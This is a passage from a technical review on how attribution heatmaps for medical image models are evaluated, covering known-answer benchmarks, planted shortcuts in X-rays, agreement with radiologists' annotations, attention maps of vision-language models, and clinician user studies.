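| Volume of the hippocampus | 6% | 41–72% | 0% |
| Thickness of the short insular gyrus | 0% | 86–99% | 4% |
| Thickness of the postcentral gyrus | 14% | 63–86% | 22% |
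| Area of the orbital gyrus | 68% | 23–35% | 5% |
| Area of the gyrus rectus | 61% | 8–22% | 2% |

SmoothGrad's true positive rate was 99% or 100% on every task. Grad-CAM averaged 38%, but it found four of the eight targets in most people, so Siegel and colleagues overstate its failure when they call it consistent. Grad-CAM's coarse grid only partly explains its misses. When they computed Grad-CAM one stage earlier in the network, where the grid is finer, the rate rose from 6% to 65% for the hippocampus but fell from 84% to 8% for the caudate.

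SmoothGrad also had a higher average RMA across the tasks than Grad-CAM and every version of LRP. The paper's charts rescale RMA within each task so that the worst method gets 0 and the best gets 1, so they show the order of the methods but not how much their RMA differs. The pattern was similar for a second type of network, DenseNet.

These results are good evidence that SmoothGrad can find a region a network depends on. The evidence that LRP's other highlights are false is weaker, because of suppressor variables. Suppose a person's hippocampus measures 4.0 cubic centimetres, and the usual volume for a brain of that size is 3.7. The corrected value is 0.3, and the network can compute it only if it also uses the rest of the brain. If the researchers blank out the hippocampus, the 3.7 can still be estimated, but it doesn't help predict the 0.3, so R² falls to zero. The network may therefore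 use the rest of the brain even though the check shows that it is useless on its own.

Siegel and colleagues acknowledge this in their supplement, although the main text treats all attribution outside the target as an error. They argue that medical explanations should prioritize regions directly related to what the network predicts. This preference is reasonable, but it doesn't test whether the map describes the network. The regions LRP tended to highlight included the ventricles, whose size reflects how much the whole brain has shrunk. A network could well use that information for the correction. One could test this by altering only the ventricles and recording whether the predicted caudate volume changes.

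A second reason for caution is that some networks predicted poorly. LRP had its highest false positive rate for the short insular gyrus, where R² was only 0.27. Such a network may respond to irrelevant parts of the brain, and a correct map would highlight them. The caudate is a fairer test because R² was 0.88. LRP still produced false positives there in 29% to 59% of cases, while SmoothGrad produced almost none.

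The choice of method can change a medical conclusion. Siegel and colleagues compared brain-age maps of 142 people with multiple sclerosis and matched healthy people. The area around the ventricles contributed more to the predicted age in the patients according to LRP, Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation, but less according to SmoothGrad and two other methods. A researcher who used only one method could have concluded either that the network treats the effects of the disease as ageing or that it has learned to disregard them.

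### The reverse order on photographs

Siegel and colleagues then applied the same methods to 7,769 everyday photographs, using the two-dimensional version of their network. LRP and Grad-CAM now had high RMA scores, and SmoothGrad had lower ones. Their explanation is that developers tuned LRP and Grad-CAM on photographs, which show large objects with sharp edges, whereas the relevant features of a brain scan are often small or have soft boundaries.

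The comparison varies more than the type of image, though. For photographs, the reference was an outline of the object, which penalises a map that correctly highlights the background, as Petsiuk and colleagues warned. The task also changed, from estimating a quantity to choosing a class. These LRP rules discard or play down negative contributions, which Siegel and colleagues suggest may help to locate objects but distort the explanation of a quantity. Gradient times input, which is equivalent to the simplest LRP rule, did well on the brain scans, so the fault may lie in the added rules rather than in propagating relevance.

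### A network built by hand

In *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023) set every weight of a small convolutional network by hand instead of training it, so they knew what it computed. Its early layers detect simple patterns in small synthetic images, and its later layers combine the patterns by logical rules, such as "A and B" or "neither A nor B". The researchers could then work backwards from the output to calculate how much each pixel contributed.

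They score a map for completeness, compactness and correctness, but they do not use these words in the Co-12 sense. Let E be the map and T the true contributions, both scaled so that the largest absolute value is 1. If the sign is ignored, completeness is

1 − average of | |E| − |T| | over the pixels that truly contributed.

Compactness is P / (P + N), where P is the sum of 1 − | |E| − |T| | over the contributing pixels that the map highlights, and N is the sum of |E| over the highlighted pixels that did not contribute. Correctness is the average of completeness and compactness.

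Suppose the true contributions of four pixels are 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, and the map shows 1, 0, 0.5 and 0. The errors on the two contributing pixels are 0 and 0.5, so completeness is 0.75. P is 1 and N is 0.5, so compactness is 0.67, and correctness is 0.71. This "compactness" penalises attribution in the wrong place, so it is closer to correctness in the Co-12 sense. A map that correctly covers a whole diseased lung would get the maximum compactness score.

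| Method | Completeness | Compactness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Gradient times input | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Plain gradient | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| LIME | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.33 |

Grad-CAM did badly partly because it builds its heatmap from the last convolutional layer. In this network, that layer detects every copy of a pattern, and only the later layers check whether a copy is in the required position. Grad-CAM highlighted all the copies, including those that had no effect on the output.

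The lead of integrated gradients is less informative. Brandt and colleagues calculate the true contribution of a pattern that counts in favour of a class by multiplying weights by pixel values, much as gradient times input and integrated gradients with a black baseline do. A different definition of "contribution" might have favoured another method, so someone has to decide what a correct attribution is even when every weight is known. No method fully explained the class defined by the absence of a pattern, which agrees with what Zhou and colleagues found for missing watermarks.

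### Planted tags in X-rays

One of the main uses of heatmaps is to reveal shortcuts, such as a hospital's marker that happens to predict the disease. Accuracy on test images usually doesn't reveal them because the test images often contain the same shortcuts as the training images (*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, 2026).

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied planted shortcuts using X-rays of hands, from which a network estimates bone age, and X-rays of knees, from which it grades arthritis. In one experiment they stamped the hospital tag "MGH" on the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty. They also used stripes and a blurred background as shortcuts.

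They checked that each network used its shortcut, which many studies of this kind assume. They added the tag to images that the network had not assigned to the tagged class and counted how often the prediction switched to that class. A network counted as relying on the tag if its prediction switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every planted signal.

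The researchers then gave tagged X-rays to both kinds of network and compared the attribution maps with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. The table gives their structural similarity (SSIM) to the ideal map. A useful method should score high for the network that relies on the tag and low for the normal one.

| X-rays and network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
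|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand, relies on tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hand, normal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Knee, relies on tag | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knee, normal | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |

For knees, SmoothGrad's maps were about equally close to the ideal whether or not the network used the tag. Adebayo and colleagues interpret the high scores of the normal networks as false alarms. Part of the similarity may instead come from the dark background, since the ideal map is black almost everywhere and SSIM is higher for maps that are also dark there. RMA would have directly measured how much attribution fell on the tag. The blurred background was even harder to detect, and none of the methods did so reliably.

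Developers who don't suspect a tag may look only at X-rays without one. On untagged hand X-rays, the two networks' maps differed, with an SSIM of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods. But retraining a network can also change its maps, and a map of an untagged X-ray can't highlight a tag.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend a classifier of dog breeds. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model. For classifiers that relied on a shortcut, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad, whether or not participants knew about possible shortcuts. The SmoothGrad maps made people more doubtful but did not lead them to reject the classifier. The median was 2 only among participants who knew about possible shortcuts and saw an explanation that tests for named concepts.

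*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion. It finds that explanations contain a significant amount of information about whether a network relies on a shortcut, even when nobody has named the shortcut in advance. Both findings can be true, because a statistical comparison of many maps may detect a pattern that a person looking at a few would miss. *RoentMod* (2025) likewise notes that experts must review large sets of maps to find shortcuts. It instead edits chest X-rays to see which changes affect a classifier.

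Real text on chest X-rays can cause the same confusion as a planted tag. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, examined the 144 attention heads of a vision transformer, each of which computes its own attention weights. On 123 of 200 X-rays from a COVID-19 collection, one head attended far more to the top left corner, where hospitals often stamp text, than to the lungs. Replacing the corner with realistic tissue raised the head's attention to the lungs by an average of 52% on those images and hardly changed it on the others.

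But the head had no specific effect on the diagnoses. Switching it off in a version trained on chest X-rays changed 4.9% of predictions for images on which it attended to the corner and 5.2% for the rest. Switching off three such heads changed 9.8% and 11.7%, respectively. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other parts of the network also carry the information from the text. Their experiment does not exclude a simpler explanation, that the diagnoses did not depend on the text. In that case, an attention map would have been a false alarm. Adding or removing the text and counting changed diagnoses, as Adebayo and colleagues did, would help settle the question.

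Medical objects make more realistic shortcuts than stamps. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes training data in which every patient with a collapsed lung also has a chest drain, so a classifier can detect the treatment instead of the disease. An AI reviewer looks at the image regions that activate each feature learned from the X-rays and rates the feature from 0 (clear evidence of a collapsed lung) to 10 (clearly a shortcut). A drain is a harder test for a heatmap than a tag in the corner, because the drain is often close to the collapsed lung and a coarse map may cover both.

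### From built tasks to real diseases

Which attribution method scores best on a known-answer test can depend on where the test places the signal. Li and colleagues built two versions of a collection of small photographs. In one, a printed number gave the class, and in the other, stripes in seven regions encoded the class in binary. They also wrote two fake attribution methods, each highlighting only the places where one version put its signal. Each method did well on the version it was written for and badly on the other. On the version with numbers, the matching fake method also beat real attribution methods in ROAD, the deletion test that fills holes with neighbouring pixels, but it came last on the original photographs.

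No one would use such a method in a hospital, but a real method can have a similar advantage by accident. Grad-CAM suits a large, compact target better than scattered lesions, so a benchmark with only compact targets would overrate it. Siegel and colleagues reduce this risk by using regions of different sizes and types, as well as lesions whose positions vary from person to person. But their corrected measurements are abstract quantities that no doctor uses, and each depends mainly on one region. A disease such as Alzheimer's may affect many regions at once, and several of them may carry the same information. The network can then rely on any of them, which the correction prevents in these tasks.

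Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers do a "dry run" before using heatmaps to look for shortcuts in a classifier. The developers train a separate classifier that has to use a known feature, then check that their heatmap method highlights it. For chest X-rays, the feature could be a small marker, a drain or a faint change in contrast. A method that misses the planted feature is a poor choice for finding an unknown one of the same kind. However, success with a bright tag would not show that the method can find a faint blur.

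## Comparing maps with clinicians' annotations: tests of coherence

In a known-answer task, researchers know where the predictive signal is because they put it there. For a real disease, the closest substitute is a clinician's annotation, such as the outline a radiologist draws around a nodule. Comparing a heatmap with that outline measures coherence. Jin, Li and colleagues (2022) observed in *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis* that the few existing evaluations of attributions on medical images mainly used this criterion, without justifying the choice.

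### Two measures of overlap

The pointing game considers only the brightest pixel of the map. If that pixel lies inside the annotated region, the map scores a hit, and the result for a collection of images is the share of hits. Intersection over union (IoU) compares areas:

IoU = pixels in both regions / pixels in at least one of the regions.

Suppose a lesion covers 100 pixels and the researchers keep the map's top 200 pixels. If 50 of those are on the lesion, the two regions together cover 100 + 200 − 50 = 250 pixels, so the IoU is 50/250 = 0.2. The same map could be a hit or a miss in the pointing game, depending on whether its brightest pixel is on the lesion.

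IoU requires a cutoff, and the result depends on it. If the researchers keep only the top 100 pixels and 40 of them are on the lesion, the IoU rises to 40/160 = 0.25. A region that is too large also limits the IoU. If it has 200 pixels and contains the entire 100-pixel lesion, the IoU is only 100/200 = 0.5. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (Qiu, 2026) drew boxes around the bright areas of chest X-ray heatmaps. The typical box from class activation mapping was 5.9 times as large as the radiologist's, which limits its IoU to 0.17 even if it contains the radiologist's entire box.

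Some researchers therefore divide the overlap by the area of the heatmap alone, but this favours small maps. Others use looser criteria for success. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026), which describes a chest X-ray system from Thailand, reports that heatmaps located 77.9% of the annotated lesions in 4,549 cases, and 83.4% of the nodules. On average, only 13% of the heatmap area for nodules was on the nodule, so at most about a quarter of these heatmaps could reach an IoU of 0.5, the threshold the paper gives. Its rule for counting a nodule as found was therefore probably less strict than ordinary IoU.

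### Controls for position

A map can overlap a disease without containing any information about the patient. The heart is in almost the same place on every frontal X-ray, so a fixed box in the middle of the film will usually overlap an enlarged heart. Researchers can test for this by moving the highlighted region a set distance or to a random place without changing its size. If the moved region overlaps the annotation as much as the original did, the overlap score reflects the size of the region and the usual position of the disease.

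Qiu compared each heatmap's box with three control boxes of the same size: one shifted, one placed at random and one in the centre. For each finding, the heatmap had to beat the best of the three. On ChestX-ray14, which has radiologists' boxes for eight findings, class activation mapping located 49% of the findings on average, including every enlarged heart. A fixed box also located every enlarged heart, and without that finding the average was 42%. Class activation mapping and Grad-CAM beat the controls on only two to four of the other seven findings, depending on the measure and method. Three radiologists beat the controls on four to seven findings, so the test is hard but can be passed.

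The same effect may inflate other averages. *XBench* (2025) tested models trained on pairs of images and text. BioMedCLIP averaged 9% in the pointing game over eight findings on ChestX-ray14. It scored 42% for an enlarged heart, 0% for nodules and under 1% for fluid around the lungs, so the enlarged heart alone accounts for more than half of the average. MedKLIP, the best of the three models listed for ChestX-ray14, averaged 40%, with 82% for an enlarged heart and 11% for nodules.

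### Seven methods against radiologists

In 2022, Saporta and colleagues published CheXlocalize, a benchmark that researchers still use to test newer models. According to *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025), the benchmark contains radiologists' outlines of ten findings on X-rays from Stanford Hospital. Three other radiologists marked the same images, so researchers can measure how closely experts agree with each other.

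The original study tested seven attribution methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion. Grad-CAM on a 121-layer network generally did best, but on average its IoU was 24% lower than the radiologists' and its pointing-game score was 29% lower. The gap was widest for lung lesions, where its IoU was 76% lower. It did worst on small or irregularly shaped findings, as expected given the coarse grid of its maps.

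The network's accuracy did not reliably indicate the quality of its maps. For tubes, pacemakers and other devices, the area under the curve was 0.97, but the map's brightest pixel was on the device only 36% of the time.

Grad-CAM had a higher IoU than the radiologists for two findings, atelectasis (collapse of part of the lung) and consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material). It did not significantly outperform them in the pointing game for any finding. Consolidation often has vague borders, and a large highlighted area may overlap one expert's generous outline better than another expert's tight outline does. The radiologists also disagreed about the borders of other findings. Their highest average IoU was 0.72, for an enlarged heart, so a perfect score of 1 isn't a realistic target for a heatmap.

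The study couldn't determine whether the networks or the attribution methods were at fault. The benchmark also had no moved regions as controls. When Qiu added them, class activation mapping and Grad-CAM outperformed these controls on only two of eight CheXlocalize findings.

On 520 findings from the benchmark, Chapagai and colleagues obtained pointing-game scores of 57.5% for a 121-layer network and 38.1% for a vision transformer, a newer type of network, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. Grad-CAM may be partly responsible for the transformer's low score, since its maps for that model had little in common with those of LIME and SHAP. The 121-layer network's score also varied widely by finding and hospital, from 96% for enlarged hearts at the training hospital to 5% for thickening of the lung's lining in Hanoi.

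### An audit of vision-language models

A medical vision-language model takes an X-ray and a written question, such as whether the heart is enlarged, and produces a written answer. Developers often present its attention weights as a heatmap. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested whether these heatmaps show the evidence behind the answers. They examined three versions of MedGemma (the original and two they had trained further), the radiology model LLaVA-RAD, the chest X-ray model CheXagent and the general-purpose model Qwen3-VL. They used two ordinary chest X-ray classifiers with Grad-CAM maps as controls.

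They first compared the most attended tenth of each image with radiologists' boxes on 637 X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection. For the original MedGemma, coverage of the true box was 0.037, compared with 0.042 for shifted boxes, 0.052 for distant random boxes and 0.048 for boxes of random size. The attention map matched the radiologists' boxes no better than the shifted or random ones. The same was true of the two retrained versions, and using other layers did not help.

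The next test used 643 outlines from CheXlocalize. No method put more than 22% of its attribution inside the radiologists' outline, a share equivalent to relevance mass accuracy. Even one of the ordinary classifiers reached only 20.9%. Many outlines are small, so it is more informative to compare the maps with shuffled versions, which have the same values in the wrong places. Maps from both classifiers clearly scored better than shuffled maps on every measure.

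Some of the language models' maps also beat their shuffled versions, by similar margins. In the pointing game, one version of MedGemma scored 39.7% when the researchers combined attention with gradients, 17.1 percentage points above its shuffled maps. One classifier scored 37.5%, 12.5 points above its shuffled maps. The contrast between the models and the controls is therefore weaker on this test than the paper's conclusion suggests. Other maps failed the test. Attention rollout scored 0.3%, and Qwen3-VL's attention never hit the target.

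Sadanandan and Behzadan's last main test concerned correctness. They used occlusion, with 256 patches per PadChest image, to map how much each patch affected the model's preference for its answer, then correlated this map with the attention map.

| Model | Correlation of attention with the effect of occlusion |
|---|---|
| MedGemma, original | −0.10 |
| MedGemma, a few layers retrained | −0.05 |
| MedGemma, all layers retrained | −0.17 |
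| Qwen3-VL | −0.12 |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.14 |

In four of the five models, occluding patches that received more attention tended to have slightly less effect. The exception was LLaVA-RAD, which gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so occlusion had almost no effect to correlate with attention. The negative correlations are weak, and on a second collection, from Vietnam, MedGemma's correlations were weakly positive (about 0.05 to 0.06). It is safer to conclude that attention was nearly unrelated to the effect of occlusion than that the two were inversely related. The paper gives no such correlations for the two classifiers, so it is unknown how well an ordinary heatmap would do on this test.

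For the original MedGemma, 14.8% of the occlusion effect was inside the radiologists' boxes, compared with 8.7% of the attention. The model's answers thus depended more on the diseased area than its attention heatmap suggested, so a doctor who judged the model by the heatmap would have underrated it.

CheXagent doesn't provide suitable attention weights, so the researchers covered either the radiologist's box or a random region of the same size. On the Vietnamese images, covering the box had a much larger effect, but on PadChest there was no clear difference. A model that relies on the right region in one collection may therefore not do so in another.

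### Training a network to produce better-placed maps

Developers can change how they train a network so that its maps look more sensible. An early study, *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2021), trained networks on both original images and copies with faint, deliberately misleading changes. Six radiologists rated the gradient maps of 100 images from each of three collections, from 0 (useless) to 5 (a clear guide to the disease). With this training, the average rating rose from 0.57 to 2.69 for chest X-rays, from 0.49 to 2.17 for knee MRI and from 0.47 to 2.50 for lung CT.

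The improved network was about as accurate as the ordinary one on new images from the same collections. The ratings don't show whether it relied more on the disease. This kind of training also makes a network respond more smoothly to small changes in the image, which could produce cleaner gradient maps even if the network uses the same evidence as before.

*Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (October 2026) measured coherence and correctness separately in a case study of 3,064 brain MRI slices from 233 patients, each with one of three types of tumour. It compared an ordinary network with one trained to produce consistent Grad-CAM maps. The second network's map of a flipped or cropped image had to match the flipped or cropped map of the original and differ from the maps of other images. Neither network saw the tumour outlines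 during training.

| Measure | Ordinary network | Trained for consistent maps | Better value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% | higher |
| Pointing game | 27.2% | 36.0% | higher |
| Attribution inside the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% | higher |
| Insertion | 0.73 | 0.78 | higher |
| Deletion | 0.36 | 0.41 | lower |
| Removal of whole regions | 0.57 | 0.57 | higher |

Coherence improved on both measures, but the three tests of correctness gave conflicting results. The differences in insertion and deletion were smaller than the standard deviation (0.06 to 0.07) across the five groups of patients on which the researchers tested the networks, so there is no good evidence that correctness changed in either direction.

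Pituitary tumours show how hard such scores are to interpret. The ordinary network classified 95% of them correctly, although its brightest pixel was on the tumour in only 7% of cases. Its deletion score for them was excellent, at 0.07, which might suggest that it used the highlighted areas outside the tumour. But its insertion score was the worst of the three types, at 0.43. Both results would also occur if the network rarely predicts a pituitary tumour for any damaged image, whichever pixels are missing. A comparison with removing pixels at random would help distinguish these explanations.

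The dataset allows shortcuts. Earlier research found that a program can predict a tumour's type from information outside the tumour, including the surrounding anatomy and the choice of slice, so a correct map may well extend beyond the tumour.

The study has other acknowledged limits. It used only one type of network, one attribution method and one random start. It also never measured whether the maps became more consistent, which was the purpose of the new training. Some training crops kept as little as 8% of the image and may have removed the anatomy that a doctor would need.

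### Several MRI sequences and the judgment of neurosurgeons

A patient with a suspected brain tumour usually has several MRI sequences, each showing the same tissue with different contrast. A doctor therefore expects a heatmap to reflect which sequences matter, as well as to mark the right location. In *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2022), six neurosurgeons looked at heatmaps for a network that grades gliomas, a type of brain tumour. One of them spent 90% of the time on T1C, a sequence taken after an injection of contrast agent, and wanted the heatmap to give it priority too.

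To find out how much each sequence contributes to the network's accuracy, the researchers measured accuracy with every combination of sequences, setting the others to zero, and computed a Shapley value for each sequence. Suppose there are two sequences, T1C and FLAIR, and accuracy is 50% with neither, 80% with T1C alone, 60% with FLAIR alone and 86% with both. T1C adds 30 points if it is added first and 26 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 28. FLAIR adds 10 or 6, so its value is 8. The test adds up the heatmap's positive attribution in each sequence and checks whether these totals put the sequences in the same order as the Shapley values.

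This reference comes from the network, not from doctors, so modality importance is a test of correctness. In the larger study by Jin and colleagues, the average rank correlation for gliomas was between 0.46 and 0.72, depending on the method. For a network that detects torn cartilage in the knee, it ranged from −0.52 to 0.35, and the methods that did best on gliomas were not the best on knees. Grad-CAM can't be tested this way on gliomas, because it produces a single map for all the sequences. The reference is an average over all test patients, so even a correct heatmap for an unusual patient may differ from it.

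The researchers combined this ranking with location in a measure called modality-specific feature importance:

MSFI = Σₘ φₘpₘ / Σₘ φₘ,

where φₘ is the importance of sequence m and pₘ is the share of that sequence's attribution inside the tumour. If 60% of the attribution on T1C and 20% of that on FLAIR is inside the tumour, the score is (28 × 0.6 + 8 × 0.2) / 36 = 0.51. It had a correlation of 0.59 with the ratings of neurosurgeons in the larger study, to which 30 contributed. The neurosurgeons themselves agreed only moderately. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and researchers commonly require at least 0.667, they reached 0.53, and the six in the smaller study reached 0.16. A coherence score can therefore depend heavily on whose opinion it uses.

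Doctors often look at a heatmap to decide whether to believe a prediction, so Jin and colleagues tested whether coherence was higher for correct predictions than for wrong ones. For gliomas, the difference was significant for six of 16 methods. The median scores for correct and wrong predictions were 0.55 and 0.24 with occlusion, but 0.78 and 0.76 with Guided Backpropagation. Even with occlusion, the scores of the two groups overlapped too much for a doctor to tell from a map whether an individual prediction was correct.

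Tumour grade also accounted for part of the difference, since high-grade gliomas had more coherent maps than lower-grade ones. Among predictions of a lower grade, no method distinguished correct predictions from incorrect ones, and none of the 12 methods did so for knees. For gliomas, coherence did rise with the network's stated probability, but a doctor can read that probability without a heatmap. The results of Chapagai and colleagues on chest X-rays are consistent with these findings.

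### Explanations of insulin doses

Coherence tests on patient records compare lists of features instead of regions. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied a network that recommends insulin doses, using the records of 1,275 hospital patients and 292 more from other hospitals. Their explanations assign credit to single features and to pairs, such as a past insulin dose and the blood glucose level that followed it.

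Some of the original explanations made no medical sense. In one case, a patient's lunchtime dose had gone down from 6 units to 3, and blood glucose after lunch had risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. According to the explanation, this combination lowered the recommended dose, although a doctor would expect it to raise it. The researchers worked with a panel of doctors to turn medical knowledge into rules, and changed the calculation to minimise

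error in reproducing the network's doses + Σₖ λₖ × violation of rule k,

where λₖ sets the weight of each rule. The corrected explanation stated that the combination raised the dose.

Three endocrinologists with 8, 10 and 21 years of experience then evaluated both versions on 40 cases without knowing which was which. They chose the three features they considered most influential in each prediction. The share of their choices that appeared among the explanation's top ten rose from 58.6% to 80.6%. The share of items they judged right in feature, direction and size rose from 52.5% to 74.3%. He and colleagues call this "correctness", but it is coherence in the Co-12 sense because the standard was medical guidance and the doctors' expertise.

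The rules changed the explanation but not the dosing network. If the network really lowered the dose in the example, the second explanation hid a dangerous error that the first had revealed. Another rule plays down missing records, although the network may well use such gaps. The formula implies that the fit to the network's doses with added rules can be no better than the best fit without them.

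The rules are a reasonable choice when features are correlated, because several explanations may then reproduce the network's doses about equally well, and medical knowledge is a sensible way to choose among them. Comparing the error in reproducing the doses with and without the rules would show whether the explanations did fit about equally well. Another check would be to change the glucose reading and the past dose in the patient's record, run the network again and see whether the recommended dose rises or falls.

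### Coherence against correctness

When a chest X-ray contains both a nodule and a hospital tag, the network may use either one, and the heatmap may highlight either one. Coherence and correctness conflict if the network uses the tag, because a heatmap that correctly highlights the tag won't match a clinician's annotation of the nodule.

| | Map highlights the nodule | Map highlights the tag |
|---|---|---|
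| Network uses the nodule | coherent and correct | incoherent and incorrect |
| Network uses the tag | coherent but incorrect | incoherent but correct |

Both maps in the first column score highly when compared with the radiologist's outline. The map that hides the shortcut therefore scores higher than the one that shows it.

Many researchers nevertheless consider coherence necessary. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that people can't make sense of an explanation unless it is plausible to them. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation measures, includes plausibility among its requirements because it makes explanations easier to accept and interpret, and notes that most other frameworks also include it. The neurosurgeons whom Jin and colleagues consulted were less strict, accepting that a heatmap might differ from their knowledge, but not by much.

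Critics reply that easy acceptance is dangerous. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that a radiologist's outline is independent of the model, so a map's agreement with it provides no information about how the model works. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) considers both plausibility and faithfulness desirable but warns that a plausible, unfaithful explanation may deceive people about a model's reasoning. A paper that Nauta and colleagues review argues that checking whether an explanation looks reasonable evaluates only the model's accuracy.

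That last argument holds only if the map is known to be correct, because otherwise a poor match with the outline may come from the attribution method.

Selecting maps by overlap can lead researchers to choose one that explains the classifier less faithfully, as Qiu's results show. His own method, PACE, multiplies the class activation map by a second map that marks whatever looks unusual compared with 1,000 other X-rays. The second map comes from a different network, which never learned any disease labels. PACE located findings better than class activation mapping and Grad-CAM under a strict overlap threshold, but it was the least faithful of the three when Qiu compared them with the effect of occlusion on the classifier. This makes sense, since one of the two maps PACE combines describes another network. PACE may still be useful for finding disease.

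Jin and colleagues therefore recommend choosing attribution methods by tests of correctness, and only then checking whether the coherence of the maps helps to distinguish right predictions from wrong ones. They consider it dangerous to select a method by coherence alone, because doctors tend to assume that a heatmap shows what the network did. One neurosurgeon said they would not trust a system that based its prediction on areas outside the tumour, but would be very reassured that the system revealed this.

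## Do better explanations help clinicians?

A heatmap may be correct, stable and in good agreement with a radiologist's outline, yet not change a doctor's diagnosis. To measure its effect, researchers have to give clinicians cases with known answers, show the explanation in only some conditions, and compare the decisions. They can then tell whether explanations make diagnoses more accurate, and in particular whether they help clinicians notice when a model is wrong. They can also detect whether an explanation only makes clinicians more confident.

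Heatmaps can raise a doctor's overall accuracy while also leading the doctor to accept more of a model's errors. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses and a model is right for 80 of 100 patients. Without heatmaps, a doctor follows 80% of the right predictions and 50% of the wrong ones, and diagnoses 64 + 10 = 74 patients correctly. With heatmaps, the doctor follows 90% of the right predictions and 70% of the wrong ones, and diagnoses 72 + 6 = 78 correctly, but now accepts 14 of the model's 20 errors instead of 10. If the doctor followed predictions at the same rates at a hospital where the model is right for only half of the patients, adding heatmaps would lower the doctor's accuracy from 65% to 60%. A useful experiment therefore includes wrong predictions and reports the results for them separately.

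### Ratings and decisions

Many studies only ask clinicians for their opinion of the explanations. *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025) showed seven radiologists heatmaps from a model that diagnoses a group of muscle diseases. The radiologists complained that the highlights were "very broad and generic". Five said they fully distrusted the model, and the other two leaned towards distrust. This feedback is useful to whoever designs the heatmaps, but it doesn't show whether the radiologists would have diagnosed more patients correctly without the heatmaps.

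Kim, Maathuis and Sent (2024), in *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications*, describe a common distinction between subjective measures, such as trust and satisfaction, and objective ones, such as accuracy or how often people change their answer to match the model's. They reviewed 73 user studies of explanations for text and tables, excluding heatmaps. Only 19 shared an evaluation framework with another study in the sample, so even the subjective results are hard to compare.

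In medical imaging, there is more evidence that explanations increase clinicians' trust than that they protect against the model's errors. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies, 37 of which used attributions. The median study had ten clinicians. Explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it explicitly, and clinicians found them useful in 20 of 22. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations protect people from the model's errors. Two of those found a benefit, and neither relied on ordinary heatmaps. One showed similar past cases, and the other gave arguments for and against each diagnosis.

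The review also reports a positive effect on clinicians' decisions in 23 of 34 studies, but this figure probably overstates the benefit of explanations. The comparison could be with clinicians who had no AI, in which case the gain may come from the prediction rather than the explanation. In one of the review's examples, a study of neurosurgeons, most of the improvement came before they had seen a heatmap.

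Clinicians' opinions can be misleading. Ud Din and colleagues cite a study of 27 ophthalmologists who often understood the explanations less well than they believed. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes how clinicians can say they are sceptical of AI advice and still rely on it. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) warns that people may also prefer a type of explanation that makes them more likely to misinterpret the model. A high rating is therefore weak evidence that a map helps. Similarly, the radiologists who distrusted the muscle-disease maps might still have followed the model's advice.

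### When the model is wrong

The largest of these experiments on wrong predictions is a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues (2023) with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Without AI, their accuracy was 73.0%. Each clinician then saw three cases with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. About half also saw image-based explanations.

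| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, the explanations recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the explanations may have made the loss slightly worse or reversed more than half of it. This is strong evidence that they are not a dependable safeguard, but it does not prove that they have no effect.

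In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, a biased AI model's explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. This gave attentive clinicians reason to doubt the model's predictions, but many followed them anyway.

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* also discusses an experiment by Prinster and colleagues (2024), which compared two types of explanation. They gave 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI system that was wrong on two of them. One group saw boxes around the regions said to support the advice, and the other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis for comparison.

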